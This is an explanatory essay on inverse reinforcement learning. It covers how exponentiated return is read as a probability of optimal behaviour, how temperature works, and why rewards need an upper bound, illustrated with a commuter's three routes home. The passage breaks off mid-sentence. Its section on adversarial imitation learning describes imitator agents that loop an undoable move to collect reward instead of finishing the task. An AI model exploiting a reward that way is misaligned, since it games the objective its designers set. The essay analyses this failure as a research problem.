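# Reward scale, temperature and boundedness in exponentiated-return models of demonstrators

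## What does it mean to treat exponentiated return as the probability of optimal behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a taxi driver, a foraging animal or a robot. An analyst observes its actions and searches for a reward function under which they make sense. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Economists who study revealed preference have much the same aim. Engineers use IRL because writing a reward function by hand is hard even for a task as simple as pushing a peg into a hole, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) remark in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer who only wants a machine that copies the demonstrator can accept any reward function that yields a good copy, but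 someone who wants to know the demonstrator's real preferences needs the inferred reward to be right. Skalse and Abate (2024) write mainly for readers with the second aim in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought the problem into machine learning in 2000, assumed that the demonstrator acts perfectly. People don't, so most later methods assume that a course of action becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. Some authors also interpret the exponential of reward as the probability that the behaviour is optimal.

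### States, actions and return

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action and the world moves to a new state, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent also collects a reward, which may be negative. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) omits discounting from its derivations, since one can restore it by giving every step a fixed chance of ending the process.

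A driver can go home from work by one of three routes. The bridge has a return of −1, the main road −2 and the ring road −4. Each return totals what she dislikes about the route, such as time, tolls and traffic lights. Nothing about the trip is random. An optimal policy always takes the bridge.

Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the returns sees a commuter take the bridge on most days, the main road on some, and the ring road once in a while. If she is a perfect optimiser, the only rewards that fit her choices make all three routes exactly equal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes two problems with assuming perfect optimality. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so the assumption leaves too many rewards possible. When demonstrations are imperfect, there is also often no reward function that makes them both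 optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. A model that allows for mistakes avoids both problems, but it must specify how likely each mistake is.

### The optimality variable

Levine gets his probabilities of mistakes from an imagined variable. To each step $t$ he attaches a variable $O_t$ that can take two values: $O_t=1$ means that the step is optimal, $O_t=0$ that it is not. Nobody ever measures it. He defines its probability by

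$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A reward of 0 makes the step optimal with certainty, a reward of −1 with probability 0.37, a reward of −4 with probability 0.018. (No reward may exceed zero, or the "probability" would exceed one.) Levine grants that this might at first look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", and defends it by what follows from it.

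What follows is a short exercise in conditional probability. Begin with how likely a trajectory $\tau$ is before anyone mentions optimality. Levine puts no preference among actions into this factor, so it contains only the starting state and the chance events:

$$p(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Next, ask how likely it is that every step of that trajectory is optimal. The steps are independent of one another once the trajectory is given, so their probabilities multiply, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

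$$p(O_{1:T}=1\mid\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)=\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big)=\exp\big(R(\tau)\big).$$

Exponentiated return is "the probability of optimal behaviour" in the sense that it is the probability that every step was optimal, given a trajectory $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the trajectory, given that every step was optimal.

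$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)=\frac{p(\tau)\,\exp(R(\tau))}{p(O_{1:T}=1)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every trajectory. When the dynamics are deterministic, $p(\tau)$ is also the same for every trajectory that can happen from the given start, and zero for the rest. Both drop out, and

$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau')),$$

with the sum running over all feasible trajectories. $Z$ is the normaliser, or partition function. The best trajectory is the most probable, and the others fall away exponentially with the return they give up.

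Most authors multiply the return by a rationality coefficient β, so that a trajectory's weight is $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$. The temperature is 1/β. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random among trajectories, and as β grows she approaches perfect optimisation. Levine notes that the coefficient adds no generality, because one can always multiply it into the reward.

| Route | Return | exp(return) | Share of trips, β = 1 | Share of trips, β = 2 |
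|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −1 | 0.368 | 70.5% | 88% |
| Main road | −2 | 0.135 | 26% | 12% |
| Ring road | −4 | 0.018 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

At β = 1 the weights sum to 0.522, and 0.368 divided by 0.522 gives the bridge its 70.5%.

In the third column, the bridge has a probability of only 0.37 of being "optimal", even though it is the best route. The word therefore cannot have its ordinary meaning, under which the bridge is optimal and the other two routes are not. The predictions depend only on the ratios between the weights. The driver takes the bridge e ≈ 2.7 times as often as the main road because their returns differ by 1. Levine treats the variable $O_t$ as dispensable. Deleting it and attaching an unnormalised weight $\exp(r)$ to every state and action leaves every later formula unchanged, but he keeps it because it makes the derivation easier to read. An analyst who only wants to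 predict choices loses nothing by deleting it. Reading $\exp(R)$ as a real probability of acting well is a further claim, which the derivation does not support.

### Soft values and the softmax policy

The result so far is about whole trajectories, but a driver at a junction chooses one action at a time. To get a policy, Levine works backwards from the final step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the logarithm of the probability that all steps from now on are optimal, given state $s$ and action $a$, and let $V(s)$ be the same quantity given only the state. At the last step $Q$ is just the reward. At an earlier step, with deterministic dynamics, the present step must be optimal and so must all the later ones; the two probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

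$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state to which the action leads. To obtain $V$, average over the actions. If all of them start out equally likely, the average is a sum up to a constant, and

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)\big).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the policy of a demonstrator who is "always optimal":

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

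This last expression is the softmax function. The two recursions look like the ordinary equations for optimal planning, except that an ordinary planner sets $V(s)$ to the largest $Q(s,a)$, whereas here $V(s)$ is the log of a sum of exponentials. It is called a "soft" value because it is close to the largest $Q(s,a)$ when one action is far ahead and noticeably above it when several are close. The step-by-step policy reproduces the trajectory probabilities. If we multiply $\exp(Q-V)$ along a trajectory and substitute $r+V(s')$ for each $Q$, all the intermediate $V$s cancel, leaving $\exp(R(\tau)-V(s_1))$. The soft value of the starting state is therefore the logarithm of the normaliser.

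For the driver at β = 1, the soft value of being at work with three routes open is log 0.522 = −0.65. This is higher than −1, the return of the best route, because the soft value includes entropy, a measure of how unpredictable her choice is, as well as return. Under the 70.5/26/3.5 split, her average return is −1.36 and the entropy is 0.71, which add up to −0.65. Levine proves that, for deterministic dynamics in general, a policy that reproduces the exponentiated-return distribution maximises expected return plus entropy. A demonstrator who always took the bridge would score −1 with no entropy, and so would do worse by this standard than one who sometimes takes the ring road. With β in the formula, the soft value becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. At β = 2 it is −0.94, and it approaches −1 as β grows.

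We can therefore describe the same behaviour in two ways. Either the driver aims for the best route and sometimes makes mistakes, or she gets exactly what she wants, a mixture of good return and variety. Both descriptions give her choices the same probabilities, so the analyst cannot tell from those choices which description is true.

### Three models that share an exponential

IRL papers often call their demonstrator "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann" without specifying what is in the exponent. The three common choices coincide when there is a single decision and no randomness, which may be why people treat them as the same.

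In the exponentiated-return model, the probability $p(\tau)$ of a trajectory is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$ times the probability of any chance events in the trajectory, where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues gave the model this form in 2008.

The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model starts from an objective. The demonstrator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\tfrac{1}{\beta}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

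that is, expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by the temperature, for the entropy $H$ of her choice in each state. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced it. The solution is again a softmax over soft values, and Skalse and Abate note that it is always unique. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step is conditional only on what the demonstrator can know by then. Gleave and Toyer spell out the relation to the whole-trajectory model. The entropy of a trajectory splits into the entropy of the actions and the entropy of the chance transitions, and where the dynamics are deterministic the second part is zero and the two models agree. They separate as soon as an action has an uncertain outcome.

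The Boltzmann-rational model replaces soft values by ordinary optimal ones:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta Q^{*}(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ now and acting perfectly ever after. It entered IRL in 2007 with Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a likelihood: given a candidate reward function, how probable are the observed actions? With one in hand they could start from a prior over reward functions and update it on the demonstrations. Their coefficient, which they write α, stands for the analyst's confidence that the demonstrator picks good actions. (Notation is a trap here. Ramachandran and Amir call 1/α the temperature, in line with physics; Skalse and Abate give the name "temperature parameter" to β itself, although a higher β means less noise.)

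A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as though she will make no mistakes afterwards, even though she will. An MCE demonstrator takes her later randomness into account when she chooses now. Suppose the driver's three returns stay the same, but she now chooses first between the bridge and a trunk road, which later forks into the main road and the ring road. The exponentiated-return model depends only on returns, so the shares of the bridge, main road and ring road stay at 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The MCE policy gives the same shares because it uses the fork's soft value of −1.87, which is slightly better than the main road's −2 because the ring road is also available. A Boltzmann-rational driver values the trunk road at exactly −2, so she takes the bridge 73.1% of the time, the main road 23.7% and the ring road 3.2%.

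The two models can differ much more than they do here. Ziebart et al. (2008) describe three routes of equal reward between two points, where two of the routes share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. The Boltzmann-rational model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, and this split changes on the return journey because the branching is different. The Boltzmann-rational model normalises at each junction separately, so routes through many junctions lose probability for reasons unrelated to reward, and the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

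The whole-trajectory model has a counting problem of its own, though. Suppose the map lists a service lane beside the main road as a fourth route, also with a return of −2. The bridge's share drops from 70.5% to 56% because the normaliser now contains one more term, even though nothing about the driver has changed. Whoever drew the map decides whether the service lane is a separate route or the same road under another name. So the shares in both models depend on how the options are divided up. The Boltzmann-rational shares depend on where the junctions are, and the exponentiated-return shares depend on how many trajectories the analyst counts.

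In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested the whole-trajectory model against the Boltzmann-rational model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They learned costs for 22 road features, such as road type, speed and turns, and then predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely route under the whole-trajectory model shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest road. The second-best prediction, at 77.7%, was the lowest-cost route under the costs that the Boltzmann-rational model had learned. The study reports the improvement as statistically significant, but it is about one percentage point over that second-best prediction. They also summed the normaliser over a limited class of reasonably good routes,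 and the service lane example shows that this choice matters. The test measured only how well the models predicted routes, since nobody asked the drivers whether the learned costs matched what they care about.

The field has still not settled on one model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate report that most current IRL algorithms assume a demonstrator who is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or MCE-optimal. They cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data synthesised from such assumptions.

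### Why an exponential?

The general form of this model goes back to 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that a person chooses an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all available options. Luce's rule does not specify the weights, and setting each one to the exponential of a utility gives the softmax. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, so if the ring road closes, the driver still takes the bridge 2.7 times as often as the main road.

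Control engineers arrived at the same formula for a different reason. Levine traces the link between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, whose 1960 method for smoothing noisy measurements also solves a class of control problems. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov defined a family of decision problems that he called linearly solvable. Ordinary planning equations contain a maximum, which makes them hard to solve. Soft values remove the maximum. Writing $z(s)=\exp V(s)$ turns the recursion into $z(s)=\sum_a\exp(r(s,a))\,z(s')$, which is linear in $z$. Hilbert Kappen reached an equivalent result in continuous time for systems that follow a diffusion process. In Levine's account, both lines of work used the exponential because it made hard equations easier to solve, not because it described how people make mistakes.

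Ramachandran and Amir also give their reasons openly. They want a likelihood that rises with $Q^{*}$, and rises faster for a demonstrator they trust more, and they adopt the exponential because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Many other functions would meet the first condition. In simulations on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards with less error than Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though the simulated demonstrators were not Boltzmann-rational. One was a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. These results support allowing for mistakes, but they are little evidence for the exponential in particular, since Ramachandran and Amir tried no other form.

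The best argument for the exponential is the one in the two Ziebart papers, where it comes out as a conclusion. Suppose the analyst knows the driver's average return $c$ and nothing else about how she spreads her trips. Many distributions over routes have that average. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957, tells the analyst to choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express a preference for which there is no evidence. So maximise $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ subject to two constraints, that the probabilities sum to one and that $\sum_\tau p(\tau)R(\tau)=c$. With a multiplier μ for the first and β for the second, setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives

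$$-\log p(\tau)-1+\mu+\beta R(\tau)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{Z}.$$

The derivation produces the exponential without assuming it, and β is the multiplier that makes the average return match its required value. For the driver, an average return of −1.36 gives β = 1, and −1.13 gives β = 2. In practice the analyst doesn't know the returns, so Ziebart and colleagues constrain the averages of observable features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The multipliers on those features are the inferred reward weights.

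Ziebart and colleagues also show in the 2010 paper that the MCE distribution minimises worst-case log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens) when an adversary may pick any behaviour consistent with the observed averages. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover, using five imperfect demonstrations made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. A controller optimised for the cost function learned with MCE did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. A rival method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal did poorly, because no such function existed.

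This is a good argument for a cautious forecaster, but it is less clear how far it applies to inferring someone's values. Maximum entropy is a rule for what the analyst should believe about the driver's trips, given very little information. It doesn't establish that her errors are distributed this way, and they may not be if they come from habit or an outdated traffic report. The guarantee also covers only predictions of her actions, not whether the reward weights are hers. In the helicopter test, the experimenters injected exactly the kind of error the model allows for, random departures from a correct plan.

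An analyst who uses an exponentiated-return model to infer what a person wants, and interprets the optimality variable literally, makes three assumptions. The first is that rewards have an upper bound, so that their exponential can be a probability. The second is that the person's reliability, β, can be separated from the size of the rewards it multiplies. The third is that mistakes are noise in the person's actions, so the model treats a driver who takes the ring road because she wrongly believes the bridge is closed as if she knew it was open and chose the wrong route by accident.

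## Why must rewards be bounded above, and is that enough?

If the driver enjoys a stretch of her way home that runs along a river, the analyst might give it a reward of +1. By Levine's definition, that step is optimal with probability exp(1) ≈ 2.72. The probabilities of being optimal and not optimal must add up to 1, so the probability of not being optimal would be −1.72. Neither number can be a probability, and any positive reward causes the same problem. Levine therefore assumes that all rewards are negative, though zero also works. He doesn't think the assumption is very restrictive, because an analyst can get around it in two ways.

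### Repairing the probability

An analyst who knows the largest reward can subtract it from every reward. The river stretch then drops from +1 to 0, so its probability of being optimal becomes 1, and every other step also drops by 1. Levine calls the new reward exactly equivalent to the old one. This fix only requires that the rewards have an upper bound.

The analyst can also stop asking for a probability. Levine attaches a potential to each step instead, which is a weight that may be any non-negative number:

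$$\Phi(s_t,a_t,O_t)=\begin{cases}\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big) & \text{if } O_t=1\\ 0 & \text{if } O_t=0.\end{cases}$$

The choice of zero as the upper bound on rewards is arbitrary because every later calculation conditions on $O_t=1$ and never uses the weight of "not optimal". Allowing positive rewards therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but $\exp(r)$ is then no longer a probability.

For the three routes home, subtracting the maximum gives this, at β = 1:

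| Route | Return | exp(return) | Return minus the maximum | exp of that | Share of trips, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 | 70.5% |
| Main road | −2 | 0.14 | −1 | 0.37 | 26% |
| Ring road | −4 | 0.02 | −3 | 0.05 | 3.5% |

The shift multiplies all three weights by e, and therefore the normaliser too, so the predictions don't change. But the bridge's "probability of being optimal" rises from 0.37 to 1. Suppose a tunnel opens with a return of −0.5 on the original scale. The tunnel now has the highest return, so the shift is smaller and the bridge's figure falls from 1 to 0.61, although the bridge hasn't changed and the driver still prefers it to the main road by 2.7 to 1. No record of her trips could show which figure is right, so the number has no behavioural content.

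*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses a stricter definition of "optimal", in which a state and action are optimal if the best policy, which the learner doesn't yet know, would visit them. That event has a real probability, and setting it proportional to exponentiated reward is only an approximation. The paper concludes that inference built on this approximation produces invalid and arbitrarily poor posteriors. In the route example, where the returns are fixed, the strict probabilities are 1 for the bridge and 0 for the other two routes, and no shift turns 0.37 and 0.05 into zeros. This is a problem for a learning agent that relies on those posteriors, but it doesn't change the predicted shares.

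### What the ceiling commits the analyst to

Any finite list of routes has a best one, so the rewards in the example are automatically bounded above. Boundedness becomes a real assumption when the rewards have no upper bound. Suppose a doctor values each additional patient treated as much as the last, with no limit on how many there could be. Whatever constant the analyst subtracts from the rewards, some outcome will still have a "probability" above 1. Reading $\exp(r)$ literally as a probability therefore assumes that a person's values have a maximum, reached at a step that is certainly optimal and can't be improved on. That may be true of thirst, but it is a strange assumption to make about everything a person might care about, and the choices in the table don't test it.

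The ceiling also applies to single steps, while the best overall plan may contain no step that reaches it. A trip of ten stretches, each 0.5 short of the best stretch on the map, has probability exp(−5) = 0.007 of being optimal at every step, even if no better trip exists. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, therefore work with two ceilings. They write the probability that a step is optimal as

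$$p(o=1\mid s,a)=\exp\Big(\frac{r(s,a)-c}{\tau}\Big),\qquad c=\max r,$$

where τ is here the temperature. For the probability that everything from now on is optimal they replace the reward by the long-run value and $c$ by $C$, the largest long-run value anywhere. A designer who wrote the reward function may well know $c$. Finding $C$ requires solving the whole problem first, and they remark that its value is generally unknown.

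The ceiling $C$ can stay unknown as long as we condition only on "yes", because it cancels. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa also condition on "no". They train a robot's controller to move towards optimal behaviour and away from non-optimal behaviour, and the second part needs $1-\exp((Q-C)/\tau)$, in which $C$ no longer cancels. Suppose the driver's three routes are equally likely beforehand, and we condition on her trip being non-optimal. With the original returns, the probabilities are 25.5% for the bridge, 35% for the main road and 39.6% for the ring road. Subtracting the maximum from the returns changes these to 0%, 40% and 60%, although the same shift leaves the predictions for optimal trips unchanged.

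Kobayashi and Yoshizawa remove $C$ with some algebra. Their training signal is the difference between the "yes" weight and the "no" weight of an action, and it simplifies to

$$\frac{\exp\big((Q-V)/\tau\big)-1}{1-\exp\big((V-C)/\tau\big)}.$$

They then multiply by the denominator, which leaves an expression without $C$. But the denominator depends on the state through $V$, so dropping it changes how much each state counts in training. States close to the ceiling no longer get the largest weights. This may be acceptable for their purpose, which is to get a controller that works. An analyst who wants to learn someone's values from demonstrations labelled as failures has a harder problem, because the answer then depends on the ceiling.

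### Other likelihoods for "optimal"

An older proposal uses reward itself, rather than its exponential, as the probability of a "yes". In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) let the reward be a yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" is the expected reward. This works for expected rewards between 0 and 1, and they treat other ranges as a matter of rescaling. To handle long-run return, they imagine that the process stops after $T$ steps with probability $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and gives a reward only at the last step. The probability of a "yes" is then $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted expected return, so maximizing it is the same as solving the original decision problem, with no entropy bonus or temperature. They used the method to plan paths through a 100 × 100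 maze with noisy movement, and it found the same policy as two standard planning algorithms in the states it was likely to visit.

Toussaint and Storkey wanted to compute good policies, and their algorithm repeats its update until the policy is greedy. If an analyst took a single update as a model of a demonstrator, each action would have probability proportional to its rescaled value. Rescaling gives the driver's best route 1, the main road 2/3 and the ring road 0, so their shares are 60%, 40% and 0%. The ring road gets no share simply because it is the worst route on the list. If the analyst lowers the floor of the scale to −10 to allow for a worse route that nobody has seen yet, the shares become 39%, 35% and 26%. A linear likelihood needs a floor, and its predictions depend on where the floor is. Multiplying all the returns and the floor by ten changes nothing, whereas an exponential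 likelihood responds to scale and ignores shifts.

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, uses the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(r)=1/(1+e^{-r})$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every reward, so rewards need no upper bound. He considers a gambler with several slot machines whose true payouts drift over time (volatility) and whose observed payouts are noisy (stochasticity). Piray proves that the value of trying a machine to learn about it rises with volatility, because the machine may have changed, and falls with stochasticity, because each observation is less informative.

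He grants that exponentiated rewards above zero exceed 1 and calls this harmless for the inference itself. His objection is to what happens on averaging over the noise. If the payout is normally distributed around a true value $x$ with variance $s$, then for the first step

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(r)]=\exp\big(x+\tfrac{1}{2}s\big).$$

The noise contributes a factor that doesn't depend on $x$, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. An agent built this way can't distinguish a noisy machine from a drifting one. Averaging a sigmoid over the same noise flattens the curve instead, so a noisy payout gives a weaker reason to prefer the machine.

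In simulations with four machines over 200 steps, repeated 1,000 times, Piray measured regret, the payoff lost compared with a player who always knows the best machine. Where both kinds of uncertainty varied across machines, the exponential agent lost 163.8, a player who never explores lost 59.5 and the sigmoid agent lost 39.2. Where mainly the drift varied, they lost 551.4, 323.3 and 103.3. The likelihood isn't the only cause of the gap, because the agents' exploration bonuses also differ. The exponential agent's bonus is the machine's variance times 20 (1/(1−γ) with γ = 0.95), whereas the sigmoid agent's bonus includes a scale factor of one half, which stands in for a term that Piray replaced by a constant. The test measures how well an agent plays and contains no human choices, so it is no evidence that people's errors follow a sigmoid.

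For the driver, the sigmoid has a cost that the exponential lacks:

| Weight for each route | Bridge | Main road | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, any shift | 70.5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| Linear, floor at −4 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Linear, floor at −10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Sigmoid of the original returns | 66% | 29% | 4% |
| Sigmoid after adding 5 to every return | 37% | 36% | 27% |

The sigmoid is almost exponential far below zero and flat far above it, so the analyst's choice of where to put zero on the driver's reward scale affects every prediction. This is a defect unless zero means something to the driver. If zero marks the point where a trip is good enough for her, the flat part is a sensible hypothesis that she stops being picky above that point, and the exponential can't represent this.

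### A constant per step is a preference about length

Levine's claim of exact equivalence holds in his setting, where every trajectory has the same number of steps $T$. Subtracting $c$ from each reward lowers every return by $cT$, and the common factor cancels. The same goes for *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), which subtracts a constant to keep the likelihood at or below 1 and observes that this shifts every value at a given step by the same amount. Trips home can differ in their number of steps, so this argument doesn't cover them.

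Take two paths, each with a return of −2. The short one has two steps at −1 each and the long one has five at −0.4 each. The exponentiated-return model gives them even odds. Suppose that somewhere else on the map, on neither path, there is a scenic road with a reward of +0.5, and the analyst subtracts 0.5 from every step to get rid of the positive number. The short path now has a return of −3 and the long one −4.5. At β = 1 the odds are exp(1.5), or 4.5 to 1 in favour of the short path, and at β = 2 they are 20 to 1. In general, subtracting $c$ per step multiplies the odds of a path with $L_1$ steps against one with $L_2$ steps by

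$$\exp\big(\beta c\,(L_2-L_1)\big).$$

The subtraction, made because of a scenic road she isn't using, makes an indifferent driver appear to be in a hurry. The error runs the other way in inference. If she takes the two paths equally often, an analyst whose model includes the subtraction will explain her use of the longer one by crediting its five stretches with a total of 1.5 in reward from attractions that don't affect her choice.

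The constant per step can be estimated from the data. When Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the Pittsburgh taxi trips, they included a fixed penalty for every road segment, whatever its length or type, which helped to discourage routes made of many short roads. The fitted value was 1.4 seconds. Subtracting a convenient number from each step would overwrite that estimate.

The analyst can keep the shift harmless by also applying it to the time after arrival. Pad the short path with three steps of sitting at home, worth 0 each, and subtract 0.5 from those too. Both paths then total −4.5 and the odds are even again, because home is now an ordinary state with an ordinary reward. Discounting, as Levine treats it, doesn't need this padding, because the chance of an episode ending is the same whatever the agent does. When the demonstrator can affect how long an episode lasts, the value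 of being finished matters and has to be set on the same scale as the other rewards.

The upper bound therefore restricts what the model can represent. Suppose the analyst requires every reward to be at most zero and, by the usual convention, gives the end state a reward of exactly zero. No step can then be better than having finished, so no demonstrator in the model can prefer a longer trip for its own sake. That may be close to the truth for commuters, but the analyst might hope to learn whether someone out for a walk enjoys walking, and this assumption rules that out in advance.

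### Imitators that loop and imitators that quit

Robotics researchers ran into this problem with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's. It outputs a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 that is higher the more an action looks like the demonstrator's. The imitator learns by reinforcement from a reward computed from $D$, so $D$ serves as the inferred reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the two usual formulas for this reward, $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative.

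Both formulas give more reward to behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) shows that each also builds in part of what the demonstrations were supposed to teach. When an episode ends, the program stops adding rewards, which is equivalent to giving zero reward forever afterwards. A reward that is always positive therefore acts as a bonus for staying alive, and one that is always negative acts as a penalty for each step. The positive formula had worked well on tasks that need a survival bonus. Researchers often used the negative one on tasks with a per-step penalty, but it can't learn a survival bonus.

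The 2020 paper considers an ideal case in which an all-knowing discriminator gives a reward of $R$ whenever the imitator does what the expert would do in that state, and zero otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, an imitator that follows a five-step expert path to the goal collects 4.9R. If one of the expert's moves can be undone, an imitator that repeatedly makes and undoes it collects R every second step forever, which adds up to 50R. Looping therefore gives a higher return than finishing the task. In practice, programmers cap the positive formula to keep training stable, so that it ranges from 0 to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for some small $\epsilon$. This bounds the reward above but does not remove the incentive to loop.

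*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* removes the bias by learning a reward for the state after the end as well. The return from the last step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{end}},$$

where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the last step itself and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the learned reward for each step spent in the absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. The discriminator sees the demonstrator arrive there and can learn how much arriving is worth. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) agrees that the extra term eliminates the bias in both directions, towards avoiding the end in survival tasks and towards reaching it in goal tasks. It also points out the price, which is that a finite task turns into an infinite one and the programmer has to add terminal states to every environment. These are experiments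 and arguments about imitators, where the symptom is a robot that dawdles or gives up. An analyst who infers a person's values gets the same error with no visible symptom, since the fitted reward simply says that the person likes, or dislikes, being busy.

### When the normaliser is infinite

Even with every reward below zero and no shift in sight, the exponentiated-return model may fail to exist. The driver has reached the turning into her own street. She can turn in, which ends the trip at no cost, or go round the block to the left or to the right, which costs 0.5 and brings her back to the same spot. A trip with $n$ loops has a return of −0.5n, and there are $2^n$ such trips. The normaliser is

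$$Z=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}2^n\exp(-0.5\beta n)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\big(2e^{-0.5\beta}\big)^n.$$

This geometric series has a finite sum only if $2e^{-0.5\beta}$ is less than 1, so β must exceed 2 log 2 = 1.39. Above that value, the chance that she turns in at any given pass is $1-2e^{-0.5\beta}$.

| β | Chance of turning in at each pass | Average number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.8 |
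| 1.5 | 5.5% | 17 |
| 1.39 or less | none: no distribution exists | infinite |

At β = 1, each additional loop multiplies the total weight by 1.21, so longer trips always outweigh shorter ones and no set of probabilities fits the formula. The model can therefore describe a precise driver but not a noisy one.

The reason is the entropy bonus. Levine shows that the model's demonstrator maximises return plus entropy weighted by 1/β. Choosing at random between left and right adds log 2/β, or 0.69/β, to this objective, while each loop reduces the return by 0.5. If β is below 1.39, the bonus exceeds the loss, and a driver with this objective would do best never to go home. No real driver behaves this way, and neither does a Boltzmann-rational one, because she gives no value to the randomness of her future choices. At β = 1 she turns in 45% of the time, and even at β = 0, when she chooses uniformly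 among the three options, she gets home after two loops on average.

If a loop has a positive or zero net reward, the sum over paths diverges at every β, so a ceiling at zero is necessary for networks with loops, but it is not sufficient. Convergence depends on a matrix with a row and a column for every place on the map, where each entry is the total weight $\exp(\beta r)$ of the links between two places. Summing over paths adds up the powers of this matrix, and the sum is finite when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. Whether the sum converges therefore depends on the rewards, on β and on how many loops the map contains.

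Levine's two repairs differ in whether they guarantee that the normaliser exists. His derivation begins with a uniform prior over the $|A|$ available actions, then drops the factor $1/|A|$ as a constant. If we keep it, the driver's two loops together have weight $\tfrac{2}{3}e^{-0.5\beta}$, which is below 1 for every positive β. The normaliser then always exists, because an average of numbers no larger than 1 can't exceed 1. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* keeps the factor, and its soft value averages over actions instead of summing. But the factor is equivalent to an extra penalty of (log 3)/β for every decision, which at β = 1 raises the penalty for a loop from 0.5 to 1.6. This constant penalty per step changes behaviour whenever trips vary in length. The probability model therefore guarantees that the normaliser exists but adds a preference for short trips, while the version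 with potentials provides no such guarantee and adds no such preference.

Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that the normaliser can fail to converge in problems with a zero-reward absorbing state, even if all the rewards are negative. They said that it does converge with finite horizons or discounted rewards. The claim about discounting is true if the discount multiplies the whole soft value of the next state, including entropy. If it multiplies only the rewards, the driver's sum still diverges, because the total penalty for looping forever is then finite while each loop still doubles the number of trips.

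Their reassurance for the analyst is that if the demonstrated trips all end in a finite number of steps, the fitted reward weights must give a convergent sum. In the example this is easy to check. If the driver makes $m$ loops on average, the fit is

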